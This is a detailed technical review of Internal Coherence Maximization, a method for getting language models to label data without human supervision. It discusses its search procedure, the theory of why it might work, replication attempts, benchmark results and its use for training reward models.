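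Bootstrapped few-shot prompting takes much less compute to produce labels. The model labels some examples, those labels go into the prompt for the next round, and the process stops after two or three rounds. Because it never computes a score for the whole set, the compute it needs grows only in proportion to the number of examples. Shrivastava and colleagues labelled 1,000 examples this way in about 40 minutes, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites that work for the finding that bootstrapped labels are about as accurate as ICM's, and uses bootstrapping in its own experiments. The two teams overlap heavily, so the second paper does not independently confirm the finding.

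### When the search goes wrong

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble getting ICM to work. When they ran the official code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search finished a batch of 256. When the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man wrote, accuracy reached about 65%, then fell to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched those used for the published results, and other researchers described similar problems.

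Stopping when accuracy peaks isn't a fair solution, because detecting the peak requires correct labels, and the method is meant to work without them.

A stray space at the end of the prompt may be one source of trouble. Llama models usually treat a space as part of the word that follows it, so when the prompt already ends in a space, a word is less likely to come next and a number is more likely. Given "The capital of France is" with a space after it, the model continued with a distance in kilometres instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved accuracy slightly when the prompt contained no examples, and more when it contained examples with random labels. Shrivastava and colleagues don't claim that the space caused the collapse, but ICM's score consists almost entirely of the probabilities of single words, so anything in the prompt that distorts them is a reasonable concern.

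Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) changed the search in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, where they used ICM to infer how a particular group of people, such as the citizens of one country, would answer survey questions. They start with random labels on everything, propose changes, and accept or reject them under a falling temperature. They repeat this from several random starting points and keep the labelling with the highest score. Wen and colleagues had found that starting with a full set of random labels often trapped the search. Repeated runs reduce this risk because one bad start no longer decides the result, but they don't help when a degenerate labelling has the highest score.

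Mahbub and colleagues also propose using the probabilities to decide which questions to ask people about first. They would start with questions whose labels are poorly predicted by the other labels, because the model is uncertain about the group's answers to those questions.

### Training on the labels

Ordinary fine-tuning follows the search. Training goes through the labelled examples three times and raises the probability that the model gives each assigned label. Wen and colleagues adjusted all the parameters of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they used LoRA, a technique that needs fewer computing resources. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones.

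During the search, the model could draw on the other labelled examples in its prompt. After fine-tuning, it can judge a new example without them, which is how people would normally want to use it. Training treats every label as correct, so it also reinforces the search's mistakes.

The labels can also serve as examples in a many-shot prompt, which, unlike fine-tuning, leaves the model unchanged. Mahbub and colleagues use a pretrained model to infer the labels. They then prompt a second model, an assistant, with the labels and a description of the group, and it answers a new question on the group's behalf.

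## Why might answers that predict each other be correct?

ICM never compares labels with correct answers, so it can produce accurate labels only if labels that predict each other also tend to be true. Wen and colleagues give a reason to expect this. The model has already learned concepts such as mathematical correctness in pretraining. When it reads a set of labelled examples, it infers which concept the labels follow and uses that concept to predict the next label. Labels that all follow one concept therefore predict each other well, while scattered errors make the set less predictable because the model can't predict a random mistake from the other labels.

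If this is right, a search for predictable labels should end with labels that follow a single concept. That concept will be the one the researchers intended only if the model applies it to these examples more readily than any other. Wen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their method can draw out only salient concepts, meaning distinctions that the model readily makes without being taught.

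### Few-shot learning as inference

The idea that a model infers a concept from examples comes from a theory of why few-shot prompts work. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) use the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, though many other words could follow. They suggest that a model learns during pretraining to infer what kind of document its input is, because this helps it predict the next word. Short biographies tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The prompt is not a typical biography, but its examples all go from a name to a nationality, and the model continues the pattern.

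If c stands for a concept, the theory can be written as

P(next label | prompt) = Σ_c P(next label | c, prompt) × P(c | prompt)

One theory, which *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) calls prominent, is that the model estimates how likely each concept is given the prompt, then averages the concepts' predictions, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model could label claims by whether they are correct or by whether most people believe them, and initially assigns each rule a 50% chance. For a popular misconception, such as that people use only 10% of their brains, the probability of the label "False" is 90% under the correctness rule and 20% under the popular-belief rule. If the prompt labels this claim "False", the odds in favour of the correctness rule become 4.5 to 1. A second misconception labelled "False" raises them to about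 20 to 1. The model then assigns "False" an 87% probability for a third misconception, up from 55% without any examples. A claim like "Paris is the capital of France" leaves the odds almost unchanged because it is both correct and widely believed.

By the same inference, if the prompt labels the two misconceptions "True", the odds become 64 to 1 in favour of popular belief, and the model gives "True" a 79% chance on the third. The correct labels are more predictable in this example (87% against 79%), but only because the model is a little more confident when it labels by correctness than by popular belief. If those confidence levels were swapped, the labels that match popular belief would be more predictable.

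Xie and colleagues proved that, given enough examples, a model's predictions become as accurate as the task allows. The proof requires that the concept occurred in pretraining and that each example carries enough evidence about it to outweigh the confusion from unnatural jumps, such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". It also assumes that the model has learned the statistics of its training text perfectly, and that a simple random process called a hidden Markov model generated every document. Real text is messier, so the proof shows only that the explanation could work. We need experiments to see how far it applies to real models.

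Their experiments trained small models on 1,000 documents in an artificial language with five concepts. The models became more accurate as the prompts included more examples and as the examples got longer. Few-shot learning failed when the prompts followed concepts missing from the training documents, and when models were trained on only one concept. The theory predicts both failures, and they suggest that ICM can't teach a model a concept that pretraining left out.

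Rearranging the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, although their order gives almost no information about which concept they share. ICM's score uses probabilities from prompts like these, so some of the differences in score between labellings may come from the order of the examples.

### Random labels often work too

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that the labels in a prompt can matter surprisingly little. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets. They used each model both to predict the label from the text and to predict the text from the label. Each prompt normally contained 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all cases. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification tasks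 and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

Other parts of the prompt often mattered more. Swapping the example texts for unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Swapping the labels for random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels from texts. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly help a model find a task it already learned in pretraining.

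A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab argues that this can be reconciled with the idea that a model learns the concept from the labels, because the texts, the label words and the prompt's format are all evidence about the concept. For example, a list of film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", makes the task fairly obvious even if half the labels are wrong.

This is partly good news for ICM. It helps explain why the search can start from eight random labels, a choice Wen and colleagues justify by citing Min and colleagues. It also makes the search less likely to settle on reversed labels. If a model still expects "True" for a correct sum after reading a prompt full of reversed labels, the reversed labels are hard to predict and get a low score. In three of the four combinations of model and task type that Min and colleagues tested, prompts with only wrong labels kept at least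 92% of the improvement that correct labels gave.

If a model's predictions didn't depend on the labels in its prompt, the labels wouldn't predict each other. Mutual predictability would then combine the probabilities the model assigns to each label separately, once it has identified the task. Those probabilities might favour correct labels, but not because the labels agree with each other.

Models may not ignore labels to this extent. On a dataset of financial phrases, random labels lowered GPT-J's performance by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues also cite later work that found reversing the labels substantially lowers performance on classification tasks. Some of the models they tested were no better than random guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels couldn't make them much worse. The models all date from 2022 or earlier, and they were given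 16 examples, far fewer than the 160 or so that Wen and colleagues sometimes put in a prompt.

### The most confidently applied concept wins

Suppose a model can sort the same 100 claims by concept A or by concept B. When the other 99 labels follow A, the model gives the label that fits A a probability of 95%. When they follow B, it gives the label that fits B a probability of 85%. The mutual predictability of the two labellings is

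A: 100 × log 0.95 ≈ −5.1

B: 100 × log 0.85 ≈ −16.3

A scores higher whichever of the two concepts is truth. The consistency rules are unlikely to change the result, because at α = 50 A leads by about 556 points, while contradictions can lower the score of a labelling of 50 opposing pairs by at most 100.

The score removes one kind of error well. In the table below, the model applies truth with 85% confidence and popular belief with 95% confidence, and popular belief is wrong about 20 of the claims.

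| Labels on 100 claims | Wrong labels | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Follow popular belief | 20 | −5.1 |
| Follow the truth | 0 | −16.3 |
| Follow the truth, except for 10 random errors | 10 | −33.6 |

The last row assumes that the errors don't make the other 90 labels harder to predict. They probably would, which would lower the score further. So a search that starts near the truth can raise the score a lot by correcting scattered errors, but the labelling with the most errors scores best because its errors follow a pattern.

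The true labels can also score lower than labels based on a superficial distinction when some of the questions are hard. A model that is 99% sure about 80 claims and 50% sure about the other 20 would give the true labels a score of about −14.7, with nearly all of the loss coming from the 20 hard claims. A superficial distinction, such as whether a claim sounds cautious, may be easy to apply to all 100. If the model applied it with 95% confidence throughout, those labels would score about −5.1, almost 10 points higher than the true ones.

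A rival concept can overtake truth even if truth starts out more probable. Suppose that, before any labels, the model assigns truth 99 times the probability of the rival. If we score the labels step by step, this gives truth an advantage of log 99, or about 4.6. The rival gains about 0.11 with every label, so it overtakes truth after about 41 labels. ICM's score leaves out most of truth's initial advantage.

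However, the search doesn't necessarily find the labelling with the highest score. It starts with only a few random labels, so the model's early predictions depend heavily on its prior about what the task is. If that prior favours truth, the early labels will mostly match the truth, and the search may never reach a higher-scoring alternative. When Wen and colleagues started the search with only wrong labels on TruthfulQA, accuracy fell moderately instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the search's ability to correct its early labels. The result also fits the idea that the model's prior has a large influence, although the search's rules on this benchmark grouped the answers according to the golden labels, which gave it some extra guidance.

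Giving every claim the same label is an extreme case of this problem. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rules on Alpaca, the search almost always did this. The rules can prevent it, but they can't exclude a popular misconception or a superficial distinction that never contradicts itself, and in some later experiments the labels followed a concept other than correctness.

### Equally accurate labels with different errors

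Wen and colleagues also tested whether ICM's labels work well simply because some wrong labels do little harm. If so, any other labels with the same accuracy should work equally well. The researchers therefore made sets of labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and used both kinds in many-shot prompts for pretrained Llama models. ICM's labels gave substantially better results every time. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task.

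For example, one set of 100 labels might contain 10 errors made by ICM, and another might contain 10 random errors. We assume that the model gives each correct label a probability of 95%. ICM tends to choose labels with a high probability under the model, so its errors might have a probability of 60% each, and mutual predictability would be about −9.7. Random errors often fall on claims where the model gives the correct label a high probability. If each of these errors has a probability of 5%, mutual predictability is about −34.6. Ten such unlikely labels also make it harder for the model to infer what the other 90 have in common.

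The result also shows that labels in a prompt matter on these tasks. If the models had mostly ignored them, the two sets would have performed about the same.

Part of the gap may have other explanations. Random errors can break the consistency rules, while ICM repairs contradictions. The golden labels may also contain mistakes. If ICM disagrees with a golden label that is wrong, the comparison wrongly counts an error, whereas a random change to a correct golden label creates a real one. Two sets of labels with equal measured accuracy may therefore differ in true accuracy.

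Labels can fit the model's understanding closely and still be false. A model that never carries when it adds would also assign higher probability to its own mistakes than to random ones. Still, the test gives some evidence that ICM's labels didn't follow a very different concept on these benchmarks. Suppose the labels were 80% accurate because they followed a rule that is right 80% of the time. A model that learned this rule from the prompt would repeat the same mistakes on new questions, so its accuracy would stay near 80%. Random errors have no rule to learn, so the model might ignore them and do better than 80%. In fact, ICM's labels led to higher accuracy than labels with random errors, which suggests that ICM's errors were mostly on borderline cases. The test requires golden labels, though, so it can't be run on tasks that lack them.

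### Do correct answers resemble each other?

The argument also assumes that errors are scattered. Xiao and colleagues looked for this pattern by having each model produce 30 outputs per question at different levels of randomness and measuring how many words each pair of outputs shared. On all eight datasets, average similarity was higher for correct outputs than for incorrect ones, whether they were compared with all the other outputs, with the correct outputs, or with others in their own group. The difference was largest for similarity to the correct outputs.

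The similarity between a model's outputs is useful in practice because it can measure confidence without knowing the correct answers. When Xiao and colleagues ranked outputs by their average similarity to the rest, a correct output ranked above an incorrect one 85% of the time on CoQA, a dataset of questions about a passage, and 76% of the time on Spider, where the model writes database queries. Ranking by the average probability of the words in the output gave 75% on CoQA and 62% on Spider.

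Some of the clustering follows from how the researchers defined correctness. For question answering and summaries, they counted an output as correct if it shared enough wording with a reference answer, and two outputs that resemble the same reference will usually resemble each other. The results for database queries are more convincing. A query counted as correct if it returned the right data, whatever its wording, and correct queries still resembled each other more.

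On two of the three database datasets, the pattern was weaker in a model fine-tuned on such queries. Xiao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may make a model's errors less varied, but the two models also came from different families, so the difference may have another cause. If this explanation is right, fine-tuning a model on its own labels would make its errors harder to tell apart from correct answers when it labels more data.

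Other errors, like the self-consistent ones that Tan and colleagues counted, don't vary between samples. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and generated three extra answers to each. All three extra answers agreed with the mistake on four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate.

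ICM compares labels on different questions, so these results are only indirect evidence about it. Labels on related questions can sometimes correct a mistake that repeated samples can't. For example, a model may get one sum wrong every time, but labels on 50 other sums that follow ordinary addition may lead it to change its answer. The other labels won't help if the mistake follows a rule that also explains them.

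### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

A model might be able to recognise its confident mistakes if researchers trained it to. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tried this with ten open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They trained each model to predict, before answering, what probability it would assign to the correct option. The training used the correct answers, which ICM doesn't have.

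They compared the model's predictions with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated its answers are:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's answers, which is zero if the model always chooses the same option and log M if it chooses all of them equally often. Suppose a model chooses one wrong option 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time. Its consistency is then 0.88, but its accuracy is 0.01.

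Before training, the models' stated chances of being right had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on subjects not used in training. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because after training the researchers read the predictions from the models' internal activity instead of asking for them in words.

The predictions were still poor at identifying confident mistakes. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, they had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Each question had four options, and the model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing. But its actual accuracy was close to zero on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong option.

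On arithmetic, the same model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues attribute this to the test sums being very similar to the training sums, while the held-out medical and scientific subjects were quite different from the training subjects. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all the individual questions, predictions followed consistency more and accuracy less when the questions were less similar to the training data. The models also learned to track consistency earlier in training than accuracy.

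Yax and colleagues explain this by pointing out that a model has no direct access to the truth. It learns from text that contains errors, and it can favour a false answer as strongly as a true one. Training can teach it how often it is right on familiar kinds of question. On unfamiliar kinds, it can at best check how strongly it favours one answer. This check works better for more competent models, because most of the answers they strongly favour are correct.

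The study used small models, compressed to save memory, that answered without reasoning step by step. A larger model that does reason step by step might catch more of its own mistakes. Yax and colleagues also measured consistency on single questions, while ICM uses the labels on many questions. Even so, if training with correct answers doesn't teach a model to detect its confident mistakes on unfamiliar subjects, a search without access to correct answers will probably miss many of them too.

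*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a similar limit. One of its goals is calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence should match how often it is right. The paper notes that calibration, unlike the other kinds of consistency it discusses, requires an outside source of correct answers.

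## Do labels chosen for consistency match human labels?

In theory, consistent labels can be accurate or badly wrong, depending on which concept the model applies most confidently. Wen and colleagues measured their accuracy by running ICM on three public benchmarks and on the task of telling which of two blog posts a man wrote. They compared Llama models trained on ICM's labels with the same models trained on benchmark labels or human labels.

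The benchmarks are GSM8K for maths solutions, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions and Alpaca for comparing chatbot replies. GSM8K has 2,560 training examples and 2,971 test examples, TruthfulQA has 2,560 and 1,000, and Alpaca has 2,048 and 933. The search used the logical rules described earlier.

The table gives accuracy on the test examples. In the "No examples" column, the pretrained model is given only the question, preceded by a prompt that Anthropic uses to make pretrained models respond like assistants. Random guessing would score about 50%.

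| Task | Llama 3.1 model | No examples | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | Benchmark or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8B | 48% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% (golden) |
| TruthfulQA | 70B | 60% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% (golden) |
| Alpaca | 70B | 50% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person per example) |
| Author gender | 70B | about 65% | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% (golden) |

ICM's labels came within about a point of golden labels on the three tasks that had them, and beat human labels by 2.5 points on Alpaca. The spread between runs was a point or less in nearly every case, but that doesn't account for chance in which questions ended up in the test set. The 1.1-point gap on TruthfulQA is 11 answers out of 1,000, too few to show that golden labels are better. The lead on Alpaca is about 23 examples out of 933, so Wen and colleagues' phrase "substantially outperforms" seems too strong.

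### What the comparisons mean

The Alpaca result compares ICM with a fairly weak form of human supervision. Each training example has one person's label, while the correct answer on each test example is the majority view of four people. Suppose each person picks the better reply 75% of the time, independently of the others, and a coin toss settles ties. The majority would then pick the better reply about 84% of the time, so a model that always picked the better reply would score only about 84% on this test. A model as accurate as one annotator would score about 67%.

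So scores of 65% to 68% don't necessarily mean that the models judge replies badly. The experiment does not establish how ICM would compare with training labels decided by a vote of four people. It does show that ICM can replace a single hurried judgement per example, which is useful because such judgements are cheap and common.

GSM8K's golden labels also come partly from a model. Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, check the steps of each solution against the benchmark's own solution. Claude might reject a valid solution that takes an unusual route. A Llama model trained on golden labels could learn to reject such solutions too, and this could raise its test score because Claude also checked the test solutions. The bias could also favor labels chosen for consistency, if Llama and Claude tend to make the same mistakes about reasoning.

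On TruthfulQA, the golden labels helped ICM directly, because the rules grouped the answers to each question by whether they were really true. Wen and colleagues write that their results looked too good to be true, so they checked for this kind of problem by repeating the experiment on different datasets and rerunning it on a copy of the data with the labels removed. One of them also reproduced the findings with different code and the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. These checks would detect a search that accidentally read the labels, but they would not detect the grouping if the copied file still recorded which answers belonged together.

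The grouping probably doesn't explain most of the result. It enters through the logical rules, and when Wen and colleagues removed those rules, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. But the grouping does make the comparison with GPT-4o less fair. Wen and colleagues say that GPT-4o labelled each example on its own ten times, and that they then trained Llama on the most common label. GPT-4o therefore had no help from the groups. It trails ICM by 9 points on TruthfulQA, while the difference on the other tasks is between 1.9 and 2.8 points.

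Even so, it is surprising that labels from a pretrained Llama model were at least as useful as those from a large commercial assistant. On Alpaca, GPT-4o's labels did about as well as human labels. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used in GPT-4o's post-training may limit how well it can judge replies, but the evidence is thin because it rests on two similar scores. GPT-4o is also old by now, and a current model might provide much better labels.

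Wen and colleagues also report that ICM beat commercial chat models by a large margin. This comparison is less informative because the chat models answered without any examples, while the ICM models had trained on about two thousand examples of the same task. Some of the advantage may come from practice with the format.

On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than golden labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and about as well with the 70-billion-parameter one. We would expect this if larger models have a clearer concept of truth. But the 8-billion-parameter model was enough on GSM8K, so the model size needed seems to depend on the task.

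### Guessing who wrote a blog post

The blog task is the best evidence that ICM can do better than people, because people are bad at it. The five annotators were native English speakers with long experience of reading and writing. They labelled 48 pairs of posts as training examples and 100 pairs for the test. Their labels never broke the logical rule, but only 53.8% of the training labels were right, so a model could learn little from them. They scored 60% on the test, but with only 100 pairs, their true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. ICM's 79.7% is well above that range.

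It is less clear how much of this lead came from ICM. When Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the baselines, the pretrained model scored about 75% with no examples, ten points higher than in the original experiment, and about 78% with many golden examples. They don't know why, although differences in the prompt may be part of the reason. If their figures are right, the pretrained model was already much better than people at this task, and golden labels could add only about three points. The result would still show that a model can be more accurate than its human supervisors, but prompting the model without examples would have given most of that advantage.

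### Bad starting labels and missing rules

In a test on TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell only moderately when the search started from entirely wrong labels. Wen and colleagues also tried random starting labels, which led to about the same average accuracy as golden ones, with slightly more variation between runs. A few wrong labels are a mild test, though, because they don't supply a convincing alternative to truth.

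The logical rules mattered much more on Alpaca than on TruthfulQA. Without them, the search usually gave every claim the same label on Alpaca but rarely did so on TruthfulQA. The difference might come from how confident the model is about each claim. When the model is confident that some claims are true and others are false, giving them all the same label makes some of the labels very unlikely. On Alpaca, which of two chatbot replies is better is often a close call, so fewer of the labels would be very unlikely.

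Wen and colleagues say that removing the rules often left ICM's best results intact but made bad runs more common. They conclude that mutual predictability is the main reason the method succeeds. But a user without golden labels can't tell a good run from a bad one, so the rules matter more in practice than you would think from the best results alone.

### Simpler methods do about as well

In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues challenged the idea that mutual predictability is the main ingredient. They listed five things that might make ICM work:

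- Examples in the prompt show the model what the task is, even if their labels are random.
- Earlier predictions become examples for later ones, so accuracy can build up.
- The search may label easy examples before hard ones.
- The logical rules exclude many wrong labellings.
- The search maximises mutual predictability.

They then built simpler methods from the first four and left out the fifth.

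The main method is bootstrapped few-shot prompting with logical rules. The model first labels a batch of training examples with no labelled examples in its prompt. Eight of these predictions, four "True" and four "False", go into the prompt for labelling a second batch. Up to 128 predictions from the second batch then go into the prompt for the test questions. After each round, the method removes contradictions.

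The fine-tuning version adds a labelling round with 32 examples in the prompt, then trains the model on the resulting labels. It works through the training set 512 examples at a time, so the updated model labels each new portion.

Shrivastava and colleagues scored each method by the percentage it closed of the gap between the pretrained model with no examples and the same model with golden labels. In Wen and colleagues' TruthfulQA results, for example, those two scores are 60% and 92.0%, so ICM's 90.9% closes about 97% of the gap. The ranges below cover GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca.

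| Method | Gap closed with labels in the prompt | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels in the prompt | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with logical rules | 83–100% | 91–99% |

(The fine-tuning figure for random labels comes from training on predictions that the model made after seeing random labels, not from training on random labels themselves.)

The first row weakens the case for all methods of this kind. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one point of its accuracy with golden examples, even though random labels contain no information about which claims are true. The near-chance score without examples is therefore a poor measure of what the model could do, and closing the gap on Alpaca is not much of an achievement.

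GSM8K is a better test. Random labels took accuracy to about 61% at most, while golden labels took it to about 68% with 16 examples in the prompt. Accuracy did not improve much beyond that of the first predictions until the second round of bootstrapping. On the blog task, random labels made the model significantly worse than no examples, but one round of bootstrapping worked as well as golden labels. So the content of the labels matters on some tasks, even if the model has to supply it.

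Keeping only the most confident predictions, to imitate labelling easy examples first, helped on TruthfulQA in the first round but made little difference after further rounds. Logical rules helped more. When Shrivastava and colleagues applied them to the model's first predictions and trained on the result, accuracy almost matched that from training on golden labels on GSM8K and Alpaca, but not on TruthfulQA.

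These results are a strong reason to doubt that ICM's compute-intensive search is worth running on these benchmarks, but they are weaker evidence against mutual predictability itself. Bootstrapping shows the model earlier labels when choosing each new one, which Shrivastava and colleagues say often makes the labels more predictable from one another. The method may therefore get much of the benefit of mutual predictability without computing the score.

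The researcher who mentored this project commented under Wen and colleagues' announcement of ICM that the follow-ups had made him more sceptical that mutual predictability was "load-bearing". Another commenter, who was also trying to replicate the work, found that logical consistency played a much larger part, along with words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" that indicate to the model what the labels are about. The commenter gave no figures, but the result fits the finding that much of the improvement comes from telling the model what the task is.

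The comparison between bootstrapping and ICM may somewhat understate ICM's accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't get ICM to work reliably, so they used the accuracies that Wen and colleagues had published. Those came from prompts with the stray space at the end, which may have lowered them. There is little room for improvement, though, when both methods already do nearly as well as golden labels.

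### More data favours golden labels

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested the effect of more training data. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, training on golden labels improved accuracy by around 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, usually nothing, and the accuracy of some fell to 50–55% within one or two passes through the data.

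The collapse happened when the model kept producing new labels during training, so its mistakes could feed back into the next set of labels. Labelling everything once, before training, prevented the collapse. But even then, the large training set gave no improvement over the small one for bootstrapping or for random labels in the prompt.

Shrivastava and colleagues think that a large amount of golden data teaches the model something new, while a small amount mostly brings out what it already knows. If so, ICM matches golden labels in the original experiments partly because the training sets were too small for golden labels to have their full effect. They didn't run ICM on the larger sets, so it might escape this limit, but there is no obvious reason why it would, since its labels also come from what the model already knows.

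### Had the models seen the answers before?

GSM8K and TruthfulQA are public, so their questions and answers may have been in Llama's training text. If so, ICM might be retrieving memorized answers instead of drawing out a general ability to judge claims. Wen and colleagues couldn't check because Meta hasn't released the training text, but they give several reasons to worry less in the revised version of their paper.

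The pretrained models scored near chance without examples, but this is weak evidence that they hadn't memorized the answers. Shrivastava and colleagues found that four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA, so the models clearly had knowledge that the original prompt didn't bring out, and some of it could be memorized answers.

Wen and colleagues also point out that they turned GSM8K and TruthfulQA into true-or-false tasks, which differ from the originals. This slightly reduces the concern about memorisation. Llama can't have memorised the GSM8K solutions, because language models wrote them for the experiment. But if it remembers that the answer to a problem is 42, it can still reject a solution that ends in 32. Remembering which answers to a TruthfulQA question are correct would help even more directly.

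Alibaba's Qwen models improve on some benchmarks even when reinforcement learning rewards their answers at random, which suggests that they had already seen the benchmarks. Wen and colleagues also say that Llama models don't improve in this way. This is some indirect evidence that Llama models haven't memorised benchmarks heavily, but Wen and colleagues don't say whether the finding covers the benchmarks they used.

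The paper's best answer to the concern about memorisation is that ICM also worked on Anthropic's own data for training a Claude assistant, which was not in Claude's pretraining text. This result shows that the method doesn't depend on memorised benchmarks, but it can't show how much memorisation contributed to the Llama scores.

Memorised answers would make the result less useful, because ICM is meant to label questions whose answers nobody has written down. A method that relies on memorised answers could match golden labels on an old benchmark and fail on new questions, so data that appeared after a model's training would be a better test. Memorisation wouldn't make the comparison with golden labels obviously unfair, though, since both versions of the Llama model start with the same memorised answers.

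### Results from other teams

The main reason for caution about ICM is that Shrivastava and colleagues failed to reproduce the label accuracies on Alpaca and the blog task. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, who did not work on the original method, had more success using ICM on moral judgements. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, they applied it with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B.

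The Commonsense Norm Bank is a collection of about 1.7 million judgements by ordinary people on everyday behaviour, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. The researchers sampled 2,024 of these because ICM's search needs so much computing. ICM's labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time for every model. The pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama scored about 75% without examples. For three of the four models, training on ICM's labels led to slightly higher accuracy than training on human labels.

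This last comparison changes the starting model as well as the labels. Alizadeh and colleagues describe the human-label baseline as fine-tuning a chat model, while the ICM version starts from the pretrained model. The difference in results may therefore come partly from the starting model.

ICM's results varied widely on ETHICS, a benchmark that divides moral questions by ethical theory. With Mistral 7B, accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 67% without examples to 96%. On utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant, it rose only from 49% to 60%. Training on ICM's labels matched training on human labels for most of the theories. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the poor utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing consequences. Another possible reason is that the two situations in many of the pairs are about equally pleasant. In one pair, for example,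 a younger brother either giggles through a game or takes a nap after it.

The third test is less convincing. It combines 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as that women have the right to equal pay, and counts how often a model fails to affirm one. ICM failed 4.1% of the time, compared with 11.97% for the pretrained models and 9.85% for the chat models. But a model that labelled every statement true would never fail, and mutual predictability rewards giving everything the same label, so ICM's lower failure rate could come from a tendency to repeat one label rather than from better judgements about rights.

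Mahbub and colleagues compared ICM's labels with human labels as guides to the views of particular groups. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, ICM's labels led to 71.7% accuracy on questions about national opinion, compared with 71.2% for labels from real surveys. On questions about the views of American Democrats, Republicans and independents, accuracy was 81.9% with ICM's labels and 81.0% with survey labels.

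Two other datasets come from papers published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 came out. In one, the task is to choose which of two replies suits a certain kind of user, and ICM scored 78.7% against 79.2% for human labels. In the other, the model answers political questions from a group's point of view, and another language model rates the answers from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.29 with ICM and 4.44 with human labels. Results on these datasets are harder to explain by memorization, although some of the text in them may be older than the papers.

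The match with human labels was weaker for other models. Mahbub and colleagues tested six models in all, from three families. On national opinion, only the largest Llama closed the whole gap between its results with no examples and its results with human-labeled ones. Most of the others closed between half and two-thirds of it. OLMo-3-7B did worse with ICM's examples than with none on three of the four datasets. But when the task was choosing replies to suit a user, the smaller model in each family gained more from ICM than the larger one.

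The effect also varied between groups. ICM's examples raised accuracy substantially for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. In the American data, they helped for Democrats and Republicans but not for independents, whose views are more varied and so harder to predict from one another. Shi Feng worked on both this study and the original ICM paper, so this study is a less independent test than Alizadeh and colleagues' work.

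## Can an assistant be trained on labels it gave itself?

The models in the previous experiments mostly judged whether a claim was true, but an assistant has to write replies. Companies usually train assistants using a reward model, which learns from judgements about which of two replies is better. If ICM could supply those judgements, nobody would have to compare replies by hand.

The original search has to fit all its labelled examples into one prompt, which is impossible with this kind of data. If each conversation with its two replies takes 2,000 tokens, 5,000 examples would take 10 million. For long inputs, Wen and colleagues use a version of the search that instead fine-tunes the model on the labels and labels many examples at once.

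### Labelling in folds

The model first labels every example separately, and a repair step removes contradictions. Several rounds follow, each with four steps:

1. Divide the examples at random into groups called folds. Claims that constrain each other, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", always go into the same fold.
2. For each fold, fine-tune a copy of the model on the labels in all the other folds, then use that copy to relabel the fold.
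3. Among claims that constrain each other, keep the label that the model is most confident about and change the others to fit.
4. Put the new labels together and fine-tune the model on all of them.

For example, a copy might give "A is better than B" a 90% chance of being true and "B is better than A" a 60% chance. The first prediction is more confident, so the first claim keeps its "true" label and the second claim's label changes to "false". The original search would have scored every consistent combination of labels, but here each combination would need its own fine-tuning run.

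Step 1 probably keeps related claims together because a copy trained on "A is better than B" could otherwise label "B is better than A" from memory. A mistake about one claim would then produce a matching mistake about the other.

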